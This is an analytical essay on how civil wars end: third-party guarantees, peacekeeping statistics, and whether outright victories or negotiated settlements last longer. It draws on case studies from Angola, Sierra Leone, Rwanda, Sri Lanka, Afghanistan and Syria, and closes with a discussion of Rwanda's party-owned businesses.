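Suppose the Delta has disarmed in return for $400 million of the oil income each year, which leaves the Capital with $600 million. If the Capital attacks now, it has a 95 per cent chance of winning the $800 million a year that would remain after a war, so an attack is worth $760 million a year on average. A foreign state has promised to defend the Delta, and if it does, the Capital will get only $200 million a year. If the Capital thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the foreign state will fight, attacking is still worth $648 million. At 30 per cent, attacking is worth $592 million, which is less than the Capital gets by keeping the peace, so the promise can deter an attack even when the Capital thinks it will probably be broken.

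Few governments would go to war over a late oil payment, however, so money may work better than force in such cases. In the earlier example, the Capital could save about $22 million a year by trimming the Delta's share. If donors gave it $30 million in every year that it paid the Delta in full, cheating would leave it $8 million a year worse off. The donors would have to keep paying for as long as the Capital could gain by cheating. They would also have to stop when it cheated, which is difficult for an aid agency that is partway through building schools in the country.

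Monitoring a peace agreement costs less than enforcing it. Observers can count the rifles that fighters hand in and visit a camp that one side suspects is empty. This helps when both sides want peace but each expects the other to cheat. It helps much less against a leader who intends to cheat and can succeed before anyone acts on the observers' report.

An outsider can also station soldiers with the side that disarms first. In Zimbabwe in 1979, British and Commonwealth troops joined the guerrillas in their assembly areas, many of which were close to the border in case the fighters had to escape. Robert Mugabe, a guerrilla leader who later became president, called this arrangement "the really vital element", according to Walter. Leaders also have a personal interest in such protection. Jones, in *No Development without Peace*, suggests that a rebel commander may accept a deal early if foreign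 troops will keep him alive for a few years.

Walter set three conditions for a guarantor to be credible. It must have its own interest in the outcome, such as investments or old colonial ties. It must have enough force to punish whichever side breaks the agreement. And it must show its resolve, for example by stationing troops where an attacker would have to fight them.

### Negotiations with and without a guarantee

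In *Committing to Peace*, Walter (2002) tested this argument on 72 civil wars from 1940 to 1992. About 51 per cent of the wars led to formal negotiations, and 62 per cent of those negotiations produced a signed agreement. The combatants never carried out almost half of these agreements, so only about 18 per cent of the wars reached a settlement that both sides put into effect.

Costly wars led leaders to negotiate, and a stalemate and a mediator helped them agree on terms. Whether they carried out those terms depended mostly on a third party's promise to protect them during disarmament and on guaranteed shares of power. Negotiations almost always succeeded when a third party helped to enforce or verify the transition, and almost always failed otherwise.

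The contrast is sharper in Walter's earlier article on 41 wars. All six wars in which an outsider guaranteed the deal ended in a settlement, compared with two of the 35 without a guarantee. Those two were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, where the parties had no large partisan armies to disband and could buy the loyalty of the generals or tribes who did the fighting.

Six cases are very few, and the coding is generous. One of the six is Lebanon in 1976, where an Arab force, most of it Syrian, stopped the fighting for a time, but most historians date the end of that war to 1990. Leaders who sincerely want peace may also be more likely to seek and get a guarantor, in which case the guarantor would deserve only part of the credit. Walter accepts that no guarantee can end a war the combatants prefer to continue.

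The weakest guarantee in the set was for Sudan in 1972. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia promised southern rebels they would be safe when they returned, but sent no troops. Walter observes that weak guarantees went with detailed power-sharing, and this agreement gave the south its own government, its own tax revenue and half the army command in the region. Ethiopian officers overthrew the emperor in 1974. Sudan's president divided the southern region into three in 1983, and civil war returned that year. *Committing to Peace* counts the settlement as a success because both sides carried it out. The guarantee had covered the dangerous months of transition, but by 1983 nobody outside Sudan was left to defend the south's autonomy.

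Walter wrote in *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (1997) that outsiders rarely stay long enough to protect power-sharing, so the parties have to divide the most important offices in a way that makes each side hostage to the other.

### Do peacekeepers keep the peace?

In a simple comparison, peacekeeping appears to do almost nothing to prevent renewed war. Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, examined 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since the 1940s. War resumed between the same enemies in 42 per cent of cases without peacekeepers and 39 per cent of cases with them. Cases with UN missions had a slightly worse record than those with no peacekeepers.

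But governments don't send peacekeepers at random, any more than leaders sign inclusive deals at random, and their choices can bias the comparison in either direction. So Fortna first studied where missions went. The UN rarely sent one after a clear victory, when the loser is usually too weak to fight again. The UN and other outsiders together sent peacekeepers after 11 per cent of victories, just over 60 per cent of peace treaties and 78 per cent of informal truces. They also tended to avoid countries with large armies. Fortna compares peacekeepers to doctors because they tend to go to the hardest cases.

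She then used a Cox model to compare cases of similar difficulty, holding constant the war's outcome, deadliness and length, the number of factions, the country's wealth, the size of its army and several other factors. After 1989, peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by almost 70 per cent. For the whole period since the Second World War, the estimated reduction was about a third and could have been due to chance.

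| Type of mission, after 1989 | Cases in which war returned | Estimated change in risk, compared with no mission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 21 | |
| Unarmed observers | 1 of 7 | 81% lower |
| Traditional peacekeeping, with lightly armed troops | 3 of 8 | 86% lower |
| Multidimensional, adding police, election and human rights staff | 2 of 7 | 53% lower |
| Enforcement, which may not need the parties' consent | 5 of 12 | 43% lower |

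The ranking of the four types is much less reliable than the overall result. Each type has at most a dozen cases, and only the estimate for traditional peacekeeping is individually statistically significant, and only at a lenient threshold. Fortna reports that an earlier study by Doyle and Sambanis found almost the opposite, with multidimensional missions working well and traditional ones having no effect.

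She also can't control for what the leaders privately intended. Three of the four types of mission need the parties' consent, and a leader who is planning an attack has good reason to refuse it, which would make peacekeeping look more effective than it is. But historians are more likely to record a ceasefire that collapsed within weeks if foreign troops were there to see it, so the data probably omit some failures without peacekeepers, which would make peacekeeping look less effective. It is hard to say which bias is larger, but the effect would have to shrink a great deal to disappear.

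Fortna measures success by the absence of war between the same parties. By that measure, a mission succeeds even if the Capital strips the Delta of everything and UN patrols don't intervene, as long as the two don't return to war.

### How many soldiers, and to do what

Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) pointed out in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace* that earlier researchers had only compared countries that had a UN mission with countries that had none. A planner cannot use that comparison to decide whether to send 300 people or 15,000. Hultman and colleagues used detailed records of each mission's personnel and found that peace tended to last longer where the UN had more troops.

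In 2019 Hegre, Hultman and Nygård simulated how different UN peacekeeping policies would have affected armed conflict between 2001 and 2013. They estimated that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two thirds, compared with no missions. The simulation assumes that peacekeeping would work as well on a scale the UN has never attempted, so the estimated reduction is best treated as an upper limit.

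### Angola, 1991–98

The Angolan government and UNITA, a rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi, made peace in May 1991 after sixteen years of war. They were supposed to merge their armies before an election in September 1992. Margaret Anstee, who led the UN mission there, compared her task to flying a jumbo jet on the fuel of a small propeller plane. The UN had sent about 350 unarmed military observers to a country more than twice the size of France.

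Neither side had fully disarmed by polling day. President José Eduardo dos Santos won just under half the vote and Savimbi 40 per cent, which should have led to a second round. Savimbi called the count fraudulent and went back to war in October. In Fortna's data, this is the only failure among the seven observer missions after 1989.

During talks the next year, UNITA refused to start demobilising until 12,000 UN troops had arrived. The two sides signed a second agreement in Lusaka, the Zambian capital, in November 1994, and the Security Council authorised about 7,000 troops. Savimbi sent many young recruits to the camps and kept his best soldiers out of them, while diamonds from the areas he held paid for new weapons. The UN could report this but not prevent it, and from 1997 it reduced its force. UNITA members joined a unity government that year, but Savimbi never came to Luanda. In December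 1998 the government attacked his strongholds, and full-scale war resumed.

Neither Angolan deal had much of a guarantee by Walter's conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union had armed opposite sides during the Cold War and lost interest once it ended, and the UN had too few soldiers to stop either army. A stronger force might still have failed. The UN sent a force of similar size to Mozambique in 1992 and delayed the election until most fighters had disarmed, and peace held for two decades. But the Mozambican rebels had no diamonds and had lost their foreign patron, while Savimbi could afford to keep fighting.

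### Sierra Leone, 1999–2002

Sierra Leone's Lomé agreement of July 1999 had a weak guarantee at first. The agreement gave Foday Sankoh, the leader of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), the rank of vice-president and the chairmanship of a commission on diamonds and other minerals. The UN authorised 6,000 peacekeepers, but they were slow to arrive. In May 2000, as the last troops of a Nigerian-led regional force were leaving, the RUF captured about 500 of the UN peacekeepers.

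Britain sent several hundred paratroopers, officially to evacuate foreigners. They secured the airport and the capital, and British officers then stayed to train the Sierra Leonean army. Residents of the capital captured Sankoh. Guinea's army attacked the RUF near the border, and the UN raised its peacekeeping force to 17,500, then its largest. By January 2002 more than 70,000 fighters from all sides had disarmed, and the government declared the war over.

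Britain met all three of Walter's conditions. It was the former colonial power and its government had staked its reputation on Sierra Leone, the RUF could not defeat British soldiers, and those soldiers were already in the way of an attack. But without Guinea's offensive and the much larger UN force, a few hundred paratroopers might have saved only the capital.

The intervention saved the peace, but the bargain with the RUF's leaders collapsed. Sankoh lost his offices and died in custody in 2003 while awaiting trial for war crimes, and the RUF's party won no seats in the 2002 election. Its ordinary fighters did better, since they received help with training and returning to civilian life. A rebel leader might conclude from this case that a guarantor will defend a settlement against him more readily than protect his place in it. But Sankoh had broken the agreement first, so the case doesn't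 show what Britain would have done if the government had broken it instead.

Fortna's study counts Sierra Leone in 1999 as a failure with an enforcement mission present, because war returned. That is correct by her rules, but it means the most famous military rescue of a peace process lowers the measured success rate of enforcement missions.

### When the peacekeepers leave

The military analyst Edward Luttwak argued that outsiders should "give war a chance". As Mason explains the reasoning, a brokered peace leaves both armies intact and gives them time to prepare for more fighting, while a decisive defeat removes one of them. On this view, a guarantor maintains a division of power that the weaker side could not defend by itself, and the division collapses when the guarantor leaves.

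Some withdrawals fit this description. Walter notes that fighting resumed in Laos and Vietnam soon after foreign forces left in the 1970s. In Cambodia, UN peacekeepers supervised an election in 1993 that a royalist party narrowly won, but Hun Sen's party still controlled most of the army and police. The two parties agreed to share power, and the mission left that September. Hun Sen drove out his royalist co-prime minister by force in July 1997. In the Central African Republic, the Security Council judged the country stable enough for its force to leave in 2010. Jones describes how a new rebel alliance took up arms in late 2012 and captured the capital within months.

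In June 2023, Mali's military rulers told UN peacekeepers to leave. As the bases closed, fighting resumed between the government and the northern rebels who had signed a 2015 peace accord. The army took the rebels' main town in November, and the government declared the accord over two months later.

In other countries, peace lasted after peacekeepers left. They left Sierra Leone in 2005, Côte d'Ivoire in 2017 and Liberia in 2018, and none of the three had returned to civil war by the end of 2025.

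Fortna's two ways of counting offer a broader test of whether peace lasts after peacekeepers leave. For her figure of almost 70 per cent, she counted the years after a mission left as years without peacekeeping. When she credited those years to peacekeepers instead, the reduction in risk rose to 84 per cent. It would have fallen if peace had usually collapsed when missions left. But her data end in 1999, when many missions were still in place or had only recently left. She also found signs that the effect faded over time, probably as missions withdrew.

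A guarantor's withdrawal can be disastrous for the weaker side even if no war follows. While the guarantor stays, the Delta gets $400 million a year. Once it has disarmed, it has a 5 per cent chance of winning a war, so fighting is worth $40 million a year to it. After the guarantor leaves, the Capital can cut the payment to $40 million, and the Delta will accept because it would get no more by fighting. The artificial balance has then collapsed and the Delta has lost nine tenths of its share, although Luttwak's critics can point out that peace held.

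A guarantor can reduce the risk that the bargain will collapse after it leaves by building institutions that will last, such as an army in which both sides hold commands or a court that the government is used to obeying. It can also withdraw slowly, leave a small force behind, and make a credible threat to return.

### Fewer peacekeepers

The UN has been withdrawing peacekeepers for financial reasons too. In October 2025 its officials said they would send home about a quarter of them, or 13,000 to 14,000 soldiers and police from nine missions, because member states had not paid what they owed. The United States, which is responsible for about a quarter of the peacekeeping budget, was more than $2 billion behind on its payments. The cuts included the missions in South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic.

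In August 2025 the Security Council also voted to end the mission in Lebanon on 31 December 2026, followed by a year to withdraw. That force mainly watches the border with Israel, so its closure matters less for civil war bargains than the cuts in Africa. But the UN had already closed its large mission in Mali and had opened no new one of comparable size since it sent peacekeepers back to the Central African Republic in 2014. If Hultman and colleagues are right that troop numbers matter, a mission that loses a quarter of its soldiers will protect a settlement less well even if its mandate stays the same.

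Regional organisations and neighbouring states may fill some of the gap, but researchers disagree about whether they are as effective as the UN. *Evaluating multilateral interventions* cites work by Heldt that found similar success rates for UN and other missions after adjusting for the difficulty of each case, and it attributes Fortna's positive result to the UN missions. Fortna's own estimate of the benefit is larger for non-UN missions than for UN ones, but there were too few non-UN missions to rule out chance.

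### The guarantor's own promise

A guarantor also has a commitment problem. It makes its promise when peace looks likely and the promise demands little, but has to keep it when its soldiers are under fire. Suppose the foreign state values peace in the Delta at $500 million, but defending it would cost $2 billion and lead to a hundred deaths. The foreign state would rather not fight, and the Capital can work this out. The promise then deters nobody unless the foreign state would also lose something by breaking it, such as the trust of its other allies.

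Stationing troops in the country is supposed to make it harder for an outside guarantor to back out, because a government finds it embarrassing to abandon an ally after its own soldiers have died. In Rwanda, however, Belgium withdrew its contingent after extremists killed ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April 1994, the first full day of the genocide. Two weeks after the peacekeepers' deaths, the Security Council voted to cut the UN force from about 2,500 to 270. The killers had apparently expected that a few deaths would make the foreigners leave.

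The UN has particular trouble meeting Walter's conditions. It has no army, so it depends on states that lend soldiers and can recall them. It approves peacekeeping budgets a year at a time, while a bargain may need protection for decades. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a mission, and a consent-based mission can rarely stay once the host government wants it to leave. In Mali, the government whose consent the mission needed was also one of the parties it was there to restrain.

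A neighbour with a strong interest in the country is more likely to stay, but also more likely to take sides. Syria had the force, interest and resolve to guarantee a settlement in Lebanon, and it kept troops there until 2005. Long before then, it had begun to decide who could be Lebanon's president, and the Lebanese factions that opposed Syria had nobody to protect them from it.

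## Peace after one side wins outright

If one side wins a civil war outright, the peace needs no outside guarantor, because the loser is too weak to break it. Luttwak's 1999 advice to "give war a chance" depends on this idea. The political scientist Robert Harrison Wagner had stated it more carefully six years earlier, stressing that victory destroys the loser's organisation. A Delta that signs a settlement still has its commanders, its income and perhaps its 8,000 fighters, but if defeated it would have to rebuild all of these while the Capital's police watched.

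### Which wars came back

Licklider (1995), in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*, tested Wagner's argument on 91 civil wars and found that victories produced a more durable peace than settlements only in wars over identity, such as ethnicity or religion.

In the best-known later test, *Ending Civil Wars*, Toft (2010) collected data on 137 civil wars fought since 1940 and compared those that had ended.

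| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that resumed | Share that resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| All victories | 81 | 10 | 12% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Peace held after 88 per cent of victories and 78 per cent of settlements, so settlements failed nearly twice as often (22 per cent against 12 per cent). Toft describes victories as nearly twice as likely to last as other endings, but that ratio applies only to the failure rates.

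Toft then adjusted for the number of deaths, the intensity of the fighting, and whether the war was about identity or territory. She found that victory lowered the probability of another war by 24 percentage points compared with all other endings, and a settlement raised it by 27. Rebel victories accounted for most of the reduction, and government victories made no statistically significant difference.

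### Why rebels might make better winners

Toft's explanation starts from how hard it is for rebels to win. A government begins the war with an army, foreign recognition and the power to print money. Rebels have to recruit, feed and discipline a force with few resources, and they usually need civilians to hide and supply them. Rebels who win have therefore shown that they can run an organisation and attract support, and both help in governing.

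*Peace through Security*, an earlier working paper by Toft, argues that a lasting peace has to offer former enemies some benefit and also threaten them with harm if they return to war. Settlements usually offer generous benefits but make weak threats. Victorious governments can threaten the losers but tend to offer them little, while victorious rebels more often do both.

Mason gives a simpler reason. Defeated rebels can go home, blend into the population and wait for a president to die or a foreign patron to withdraw. The ministers and generals of a fallen government are too well known to hide this way. But they can still cross a border, as Rwanda's defeated army did in 1994.

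Toft's main example is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's rebels took power in 1986. They turned their wartime committees into a system of elected councils, in which every adult belonged to a village council. They also gave senior posts to leaders of other parties and took soldiers from opposing armies into their own. Income per head was 58 per cent of its level at independence when they took power, and had risen to 80 per cent of that level by 1997.

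Toft's description of Uganda since 1986 as "remarkably stable" is generous. Northern soldiers revolted, and then the Lord's Resistance Army launched its own revolt and terrorised the north for about twenty years. Toft acknowledges that war, and also that Museveni blocked important democratic reforms. Museveni was still president in 2026.

### How much the figures can bear

The gap in the rate of renewed war between victories and settlements depends on very few wars. If two of the five failed settlements had held, the rate after settlements would have been 13 per cent, almost the same as after victories. Toft's working paper had counted seven failures among 24 settlements, or 29 per cent, so modest changes to the list of wars matter.

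Toft's list also includes ten colonial wars, which some other researchers leave out. A colonial power that loses can take its army home, which makes another war less likely in a way that doesn't apply to the Capital and the Delta. But even if all ten were rebel victories that lasted, removing them would raise the failure rate after rebel victories only from 6 to 9 per cent.

Fortna's work on peacekeeping also associated victory with longer peace, but Walter's 2004 study of repeated civil wars found that victory had no reliable effect. Licklider and Toft both found that it mattered whether a war was fought over identity, whereas Quinn, Mason and Gurses found that ethnic wars were no more likely to recur than others. Toft attributes this disagreement to their dataset, which omits several wars of independence and failed settlements.

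Some endings are also hard to classify. In a Big Think interview, *How Rebel Victories Stop Civil Wars While Foreign Intervention Prolongs Them*, Toft describes South Sudan's independence as a rebel victory. But the south became independent through the 2005 agreement and a referendum. Walter's *Designing Transitions from Civil War* counts an ending as a decisive victory only if the loser stops fighting without demanding major concessions, and a vote on independence is a very large concession. If South Sudan was a rebel victory, the winners were fighting each other less than three years after independence.

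### Fewer victories

Toft's data, like Mason's counts, show a shift from victories to settlements after the Cold War. Victories ended at least three quarters of the civil wars that finished in each decade from the 1940s to the 1980s, but only 41 per cent in the 1990s, the same share as settlements.

Toft thinks the main reasons are that the superpowers stopped arming their clients and that the United States came under pressure to halt other countries' wars. According to Toft, Fortna's paper *Where Have All the Victories Gone?* gave more weight to improvements in peacekeeping.

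If Fortna is right, an average over sixty years may be a poor guide to what a settlement can achieve today, because most of the older settlements had no large UN force to protect them. Toft adjusted for the decade in a working paper and found that the advantage of victory became stronger, but only eight of the paper's 24 settlements were reached before 1990, which is too few for a good comparison. The simple percentages may also be biased in the other direction, making settlements look more durable than they are, because settlements from the 1990s had less time to fail than victories from the 1940s.

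A more basic problem is that mediators can propose a settlement but can't choose victory. In Toft's data, wars that ended in victory lasted five and a half years on average, while those that ended in settlements lasted more than fourteen. Many of the wars that ended in settlements were probably ones that neither side could win. Suppose that letting such a war continue would eventually produce a winner and cut the risk of another war from 22 to 12 per cent, and that a new war would last ten years. The lower risk would save one year of war on average, so letting the war continue would lead to more years of war overall if the winner needed more than a year to win.

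Toft recommends making settlements more like victories by putting far more effort into building a single army and police force that can punish anyone who breaks the agreement. She doesn't recommend leaving the two sides to fight.

### What winners do to losers

Licklider also found that genocide was more likely after identity wars that ended in victory than after those that ended in a settlement. A mediator who wants to save lives therefore has to weigh the higher risk of renewed war after a settlement against the higher risk that a winner will massacre the losers.

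Recurrence rates don't include massacres by the winning side after a war. In Toft's data, a conflict counts as a civil war only if the stronger side suffered at least 5 per cent of the casualties, a rule meant to exclude massacres and genocides. If the Capital defeats the Delta and then kills 50,000 unarmed people in the Delta's villages, this does not count as a resumption of the war. The killing may even make a later war less likely, which would make victories appear better at preventing war from recurring.

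Toft's figures on political freedom are more favourable to rebels. They use the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for the harshest dictatorship to 10 for the fullest democracy. Countries became one or two points more repressive in the decades after a government victory. After a rebel victory they became more than one point freer within ten years and more than twice that within twenty, although most were still authoritarian. Settlements brought a rapid gain of nearly five points, probably because they required elections, but twenty years later these countries were almost six points below where they had started. That last figure comes largely from the few settlements before the 1990s. Economic growth did not differ much by type of ending.

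Levitsky and Way (2022) are much less hopeful about the politics of victorious rebels. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, they found that regimes which came to power through violent revolution and then tried to transform society lasted far longer than other dictatorships. They attribute this to the conflict that radical policies provoke with powerful enemies at home and abroad. That conflict destroys some regimes early, but those that survive tend to have a united leadership, a large army loyal to the party, and no independent church, landowning class or old officer corps that could organise opposition.

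Toft's findings can be reconciled with Levitsky and Way's, because Toft measures whether war returned, while Levitsky and Way measure whether the rulers stayed in power. Levitsky and Way argue that another war soon after the victory can help a regime endure, but Toft would count that war as a failure of peace. Their theory also covers only some of the cases in Toft's table, because many victorious rebels, such as Museveni's, had no plan to remake society.

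### Rwanda after 1994

The mostly Tutsi Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) took power in July 1994. It formed a coalition with several parties from the failed 1993 agreement but gave itself the ministries that the agreement had reserved for the late president's party. Pasteur Bizimungu, a Hutu member of the party, became president, and the RPF's military commander, Paul Kagame, became vice-president.

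The coalition soon narrowed. The prime minister and the interior minister, both Hutu, left in August 1995 after disputes over killings by the army and other issues. Gunmen murdered the former interior minister, Seth Sendashonga, in Nairobi in 1998. Bizimungu resigned in 2000, started his own party and went to prison. Kagame replaced him as president and officially won 99 per cent of the vote in 2024.

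The RPF fought the remnants of the old army mostly outside Rwanda. Its troops invaded Zaire in 1996 to break up refugee camps from which these remnants were launching raids. UN investigators later concluded that the invading forces had probably killed tens of thousands of Hutu refugees, many of them women and children. Fighters returning from Zaire waged an insurgency in north-western Rwanda in 1997 and 1998, which the RPF's army crushed.

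Rwanda has not had another war on that scale within its borders since the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) won in 1994. Child mortality fell by about three quarters between 2000 and 2020, and the RPF, which also owns large businesses, has run a far more effective government than most poor countries have. The defeated side included people who had organised a genocide, so the RPF had strong reasons not to share the army with them. But its security forces also shut out Hutu politicians who had opposed the genocide, and much of the violence moved to eastern Congo, so it isn't counted in Rwanda's record.

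### Sri Lanka after 2009

In May 2009, Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers, who had fought for a separate state in the north and east. In the last months of the war, the Tigers held civilians as human shields and shot some who tried to escape, while the army shelled areas it had told civilians to enter. A UN panel thought as many as 40,000 civilians might have died. The government then detained nearly 300,000 displaced Tamils in guarded camps, most of them for several months.

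The war has not resumed. With their leaders dead, the Tigers could not rebuild, which fits Wagner's argument well. President Mahinda Rajapaksa used his popularity among the Sinhalese majority to remove the limit on presidential terms in 2010. The army kept many troops in the north and held on to a good deal of private land there.

In Sri Lanka, unlike in Rwanda, voters later removed the war's victor. Rajapaksa left office after losing the 2015 election, in which Tamils strongly supported his opponent. He had destroyed the Tigers but left the existing courts, parties and elections in place. Levitsky and Way's argument may explain why this matters, since a government that defeats a rebellion usually keeps the old institutions, while revolutionaries may destroy them.

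### Afghanistan since 2021

The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, after the United States had withdrawn most of its troops and the Afghan army had collapsed. They formed an all-male cabinet made up almost entirely of Taliban, most of them Pashtun. They declared an amnesty for their former enemies, but by June 2023 the UN mission had recorded at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and soldiers.

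The war between the Taliban and the old government ended, and far fewer Afghans died in fighting than before. Islamic State continued to bomb civilians and Taliban officials, and small groups from the former army carried out attacks without holding much territory. The Taliban's opium ban also gives some support to Toft's point about organisation. After they imposed it in 2022, the area under poppies fell by about 95 per cent in a year, a reduction the previous government never came close to achieving.

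Political freedom fell after the Taliban returned to power, whereas Toft found that it rose on average. The Taliban barred girls from secondary school and women from universities and most jobs with aid organisations. They had won a civil war before, only to lose power to a foreign enemy in 2001, and Levitsky and Way count that first government among the radical regimes that failed early. The second has had a few quiet years, which is too short a time to judge whether it will last.

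### Syria since December 2024

Syrian rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa captured Damascus on 8 December 2024, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. But the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led force that the United States had armed against Islamic State, still held roughly a quarter of the country, including its largest oilfields.

In early March 2025, Assad loyalists attacked the new government's forces on the coast. Government troops and allied fighters responded by killing large numbers of Alawites, members of Assad's religious minority. UN investigators estimated that about 1,400 people died, mostly civilians.

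On 10 March, al-Sharaa and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed to merge the north-east's armed forces, administration, border crossings and oilfields into the Syrian state by the end of the year. The agreement recognised the Kurds' right to citizenship but didn't settle whether SDF fighters would join the army as complete units or one by one, or how much authority the region would keep. The massacres on the coast and more killings in July in the mainly Druze province of Suwayda gave the SDF good reasons not to disarm first.

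The deadline passed without a merger. In January 2026 government forces drove Kurdish fighters from their districts in Aleppo and then advanced east. Many of the SDF's Arab fighters and tribal allies changed sides, and within days the SDF had lost Raqqa, Deir ez-Zor and the main oilfields. The United States did not defend the SDF, and the American envoy said its original role against Islamic State had largely expired.

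A new agreement on 30 January gave the SDF three brigades in a new army division, with another brigade from the Kurdish town of Kobani. Government security forces would enter the remaining Kurdish cities, and the state would absorb the region's administration. Al-Sharaa had also issued a decree recognising Kurdish as a national language and granting citizenship to stateless Kurds.

The SDF kept some units together but lost most of its territory and income. It might have got better terms by merging in the spring of 2025, when it was stronger, but merging would have meant giving up the army it needed to enforce those terms. The January agreement was formally a renegotiation, but it followed an offensive that left the SDF with little choice.

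### What quiet says about the losers

Peace after a complete victory is weak evidence of how the losers are doing. In the earlier example, a disarmed Delta could expect only $40 million a year from another war. If raising a new army would cost it the equivalent of $50 million a year, it won't rebel whether the Capital gives it $300 million or nothing, so an observer who sees only ten years of peace can't tell which it received.

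The same peace would have been much more informative before the Delta's defeat. When the Delta still had an army and a lasting 60 per cent chance of winning, it would have fought if it was offered less than $480 million a year. If it understood its own strength and still kept the peace, it was probably getting at least that much.

People may keep the peace after a defeat because they are content or because they are sick of war. Telling which requires evidence they can give without rebelling, such as votes. In 2013 Sri Lanka's government allowed the first election for a council in the Northern Province, and a Tamil party that wanted self-government won 30 of the 38 seats. Four years without fighting did not mean that Tamil voters accepted rule from the capital. In the 2024 parliamentary election, the national governing party came first in Jaffna, the north's main Tamil district, which suggests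 that some voters' priorities had changed. Rwanda's official results are far less informative, because the authorities had barred Kagame's most serious critics from standing.

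## Businesses owned by victorious rebel movements

Rwanda's ruling party, the RPF, pays for its election campaigns partly with dividends from a holding company it owns outright. The company, Crystal Ventures, sells milk, builds roads and guards offices, and it started with money supporters had given for the war. The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which led Ethiopia's ruling coalition for 27 years, built up a similar group of companies from its wartime funds. The TPLF lost national power in 2018, so its history shows the value of such companies to a party that no longer controls the state.

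### From war chest to holding company

Suppose the Delta wins its war outright and has $50 million left over. If its leader divides the money among his ten senior commanders, each gets $5 million and can keep a small army of his own. If he instead invests the money in a company that earns 12 per cent a year, the party has $6 million a year for organisers, campaigns and pensions, and no commander can take a share with him if he leaves. A commander who quarrels with the leader loses his salary and his seat on the company's board.

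The Delta also runs the government now, so it can give its company the only licence to import cement. The profits pay for politics without a new tax, and the leader doesn't have to ask merchants for donations and owe them favours. His former enemies add to these profits whenever they buy cement. They also can't import it themselves, which makes it harder for them to become rich enough to finance a rival party.

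### Crystal Ventures

*Developmental patrimonialism?* (Booth and Golooba-Mutebi 2011) traces Crystal Ventures, the company owned by the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), to the movement's wartime "production department". After its victory, the RPF turned the department into Tri-Star Investments, which it later renamed Crystal Ventures. The starting money came from contributions by supporters, especially exiles, that the RPF had not spent by the end of the war. Tri-Star first imported scarce goods and paid civil servants' salaries, so for a time the party was subsidising the state. It then expanded into housing, security guards, bottled water and dairy products.

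Two other ventures were much more profitable. During the Congo wars, Tri-Star's subsidiary Rwanda Metals bought minerals from Congolese traders and sold them abroad. Tri-Star sold it soon after 2002 because of foreign criticism. In 1998 Tri-Star also put up most of the money to bring MTN, a South African mobile phone company, to Rwanda, which international operators thought was too small a market. Tri-Star held about 65 per cent of the shares at first and gradually sold many of them to MTN for five to ten times what it had invested.

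Booth and Golooba-Mutebi chiefly argue that the RPF kept this money out of individual hands. Even at the height of the Congo wars, Rwandan officers were under strong pressure not to be seen getting rich, unlike Ugandan officers. People in Kigali tease newly appointed officials by asking whether they have their pink prison uniforms ready. Some politicians and soldiers resented losing what they regarded as the legitimate spoils of victory, and Booth and Golooba-Mutebi think this contributed to several high-level defections. Kagame lost some allies this way, but the defectors could not take businesses such as mines or phone companies with them.

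The group's size is uncertain. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, calls it the country's largest private-sector employer. Financial Afrik (2025) put its portfolio at $1.8 billion, while the website Wildcats and Black Sheep cites an internal estimate of half a billion. Financial Afrik also wrongly describes the company as public, so its figure is less trustworthy. Some of the gap may come from counting the full value of projects in which the group has only a share.

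### Did the party's profits help Rwanda develop?

Booth and Golooba-Mutebi argue that poor countries can't avoid rents, and that growth is most likely where the leadership controls them and expects to stay in power. A president who controls the rents but expects to fall next year will probably steal them, while one who plans for decades but can't control his ministers can't stop them from stealing. They call the combination of control and long-term planning "developmental patrimonialism" and think, with some reservations, that Rwanda has had it since 2000.

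The economic argument for these businesses is that they can bear losses while their managers learn. Suppose a fruit-processing plant loses $2 million a year for five years while its managers learn the business, then earns $3 million a year. A bank may refuse to wait that long, but a party that expects to govern for decades can wait. Once the plant works, other investors can copy it or hire its staff. The MTN venture is the clearest success, because it brought mobile phones to Rwanda earlier than they would otherwise have arrived, and other operators followed.

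The political scientist Nic Cheeseman, quoted in Opalo's *What is the “Rwanda Model” of development?* (2018), credits party-owned companies and careful management of agriculture with Rwanda's growth of around 8 per cent a year between 2001 and 2013. The official poverty rate fell from 57 per cent in 2005 to 45 per cent in 2010. But these national figures can't show how much the companies contributed, especially as Rwanda was also receiving a great deal of aid and recovering from a genocide. Booth and Golooba-Mutebi concede that the country's recent growth had matched but not consistently exceeded that of its best-performing neighbours. They consider this respectable for a small, landlocked country with few minerals.

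*Rwanda's ruling party-owned enterprises* (Gokgur 2012) examines the claim that these firms explained the recovery. Gokgur calls them "party-statals" and groups them with companies owned by the state and the army. The grouping is relevant to the objection that party-owned firms crowd out private business, because a private dairy may have to compete with all three. If a competitor's owners also appoint the tax inspectors, a sensible investor may never build the dairy, and the lost investment will not appear in any statistics.

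Booth and Golooba-Mutebi admit that Rwanda attracted less foreign investment than Uganda and even Tanzania, although it was an easier place to start a business. They blame the small market, the distance from the sea and the shortage of minerals, and treat fear of the party's companies as mostly an image problem. This is plausible but hard to check, and Uganda, which attracted more investment, is also landlocked. They also report that most of the group's firms already faced intense competition from foreign-owned ones, whereas Southworld's *Rwanda. The power of Kagame* claims that the group monopolises production. The level of competition may vary by industry, since a road builder can face several Chinese competitors while a dairy faces hardly any.

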